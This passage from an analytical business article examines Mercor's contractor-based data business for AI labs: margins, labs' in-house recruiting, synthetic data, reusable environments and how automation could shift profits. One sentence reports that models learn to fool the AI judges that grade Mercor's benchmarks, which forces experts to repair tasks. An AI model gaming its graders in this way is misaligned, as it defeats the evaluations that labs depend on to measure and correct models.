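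### What could reduce the need for contractors

The more a lab orders from Mercor, the more it can save by recruiting experts itself. By an earlier estimate, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each spend an average of $455 million a year with Mercor. At a 33% margin, Mercor keeps about $150 million of that. A lab could instead hire 500 people to find and manage experts. Assuming each costs $200,000 a year, the lab would pay them $100 million and still save money. If Mercor raised its margin to the 46% it forecasts for 2027, it would keep $209 million, giving the lab more reason to leave.

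周一笑 writes that labs are already building their own data teams but still buy from outside. A lab with its own network would have to find work for its recruiters between projects and take on the legal risk of using contractors. Labs could also do part of the work in-house and still increase their total orders to suppliers, and Mercor's growth in 2026 is consistent with that.

AI can also take over some of the contractors' work. AI judges already do most of the grading for Mercor's benchmarks, but they create work for experts, who have to repair tasks when models learn to fool the judges.

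Nvidia's orders from Mercor grew in 2026 even though the company relies heavily on synthetic data, which AI models generate, for Nemotron. Nvidia seems to be using experts for data its models cannot generate reliably, and the range of such data could shrink as the models improve.

Reusable environments are a more immediate threat to contractors' hours, and Mercor is investing in them. Once Deeptune has copied a program, many labs can use the copy, and AI models could write some of the tasks. Mercor already assumes something like this in forecasting a 56% margin. At that margin, contractors could receive at most 44% of revenue, down from about two-thirds in the first half of 2026.

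Mercor would benefit from automation only if it could keep the savings. Suppose a lab pays $1,000 for a task, of which $670 goes to contractors, and better tools cut the contractors' hours in half. If the price stays the same, Mercor's gross profit rises from $330 to $665. But if Handshake or Surge has the same tools, competition could push the price down to $500, and Mercor would earn $165 per task at its current margin. Labs would then have to order twice as many tasks to keep Mercor's revenue the same.
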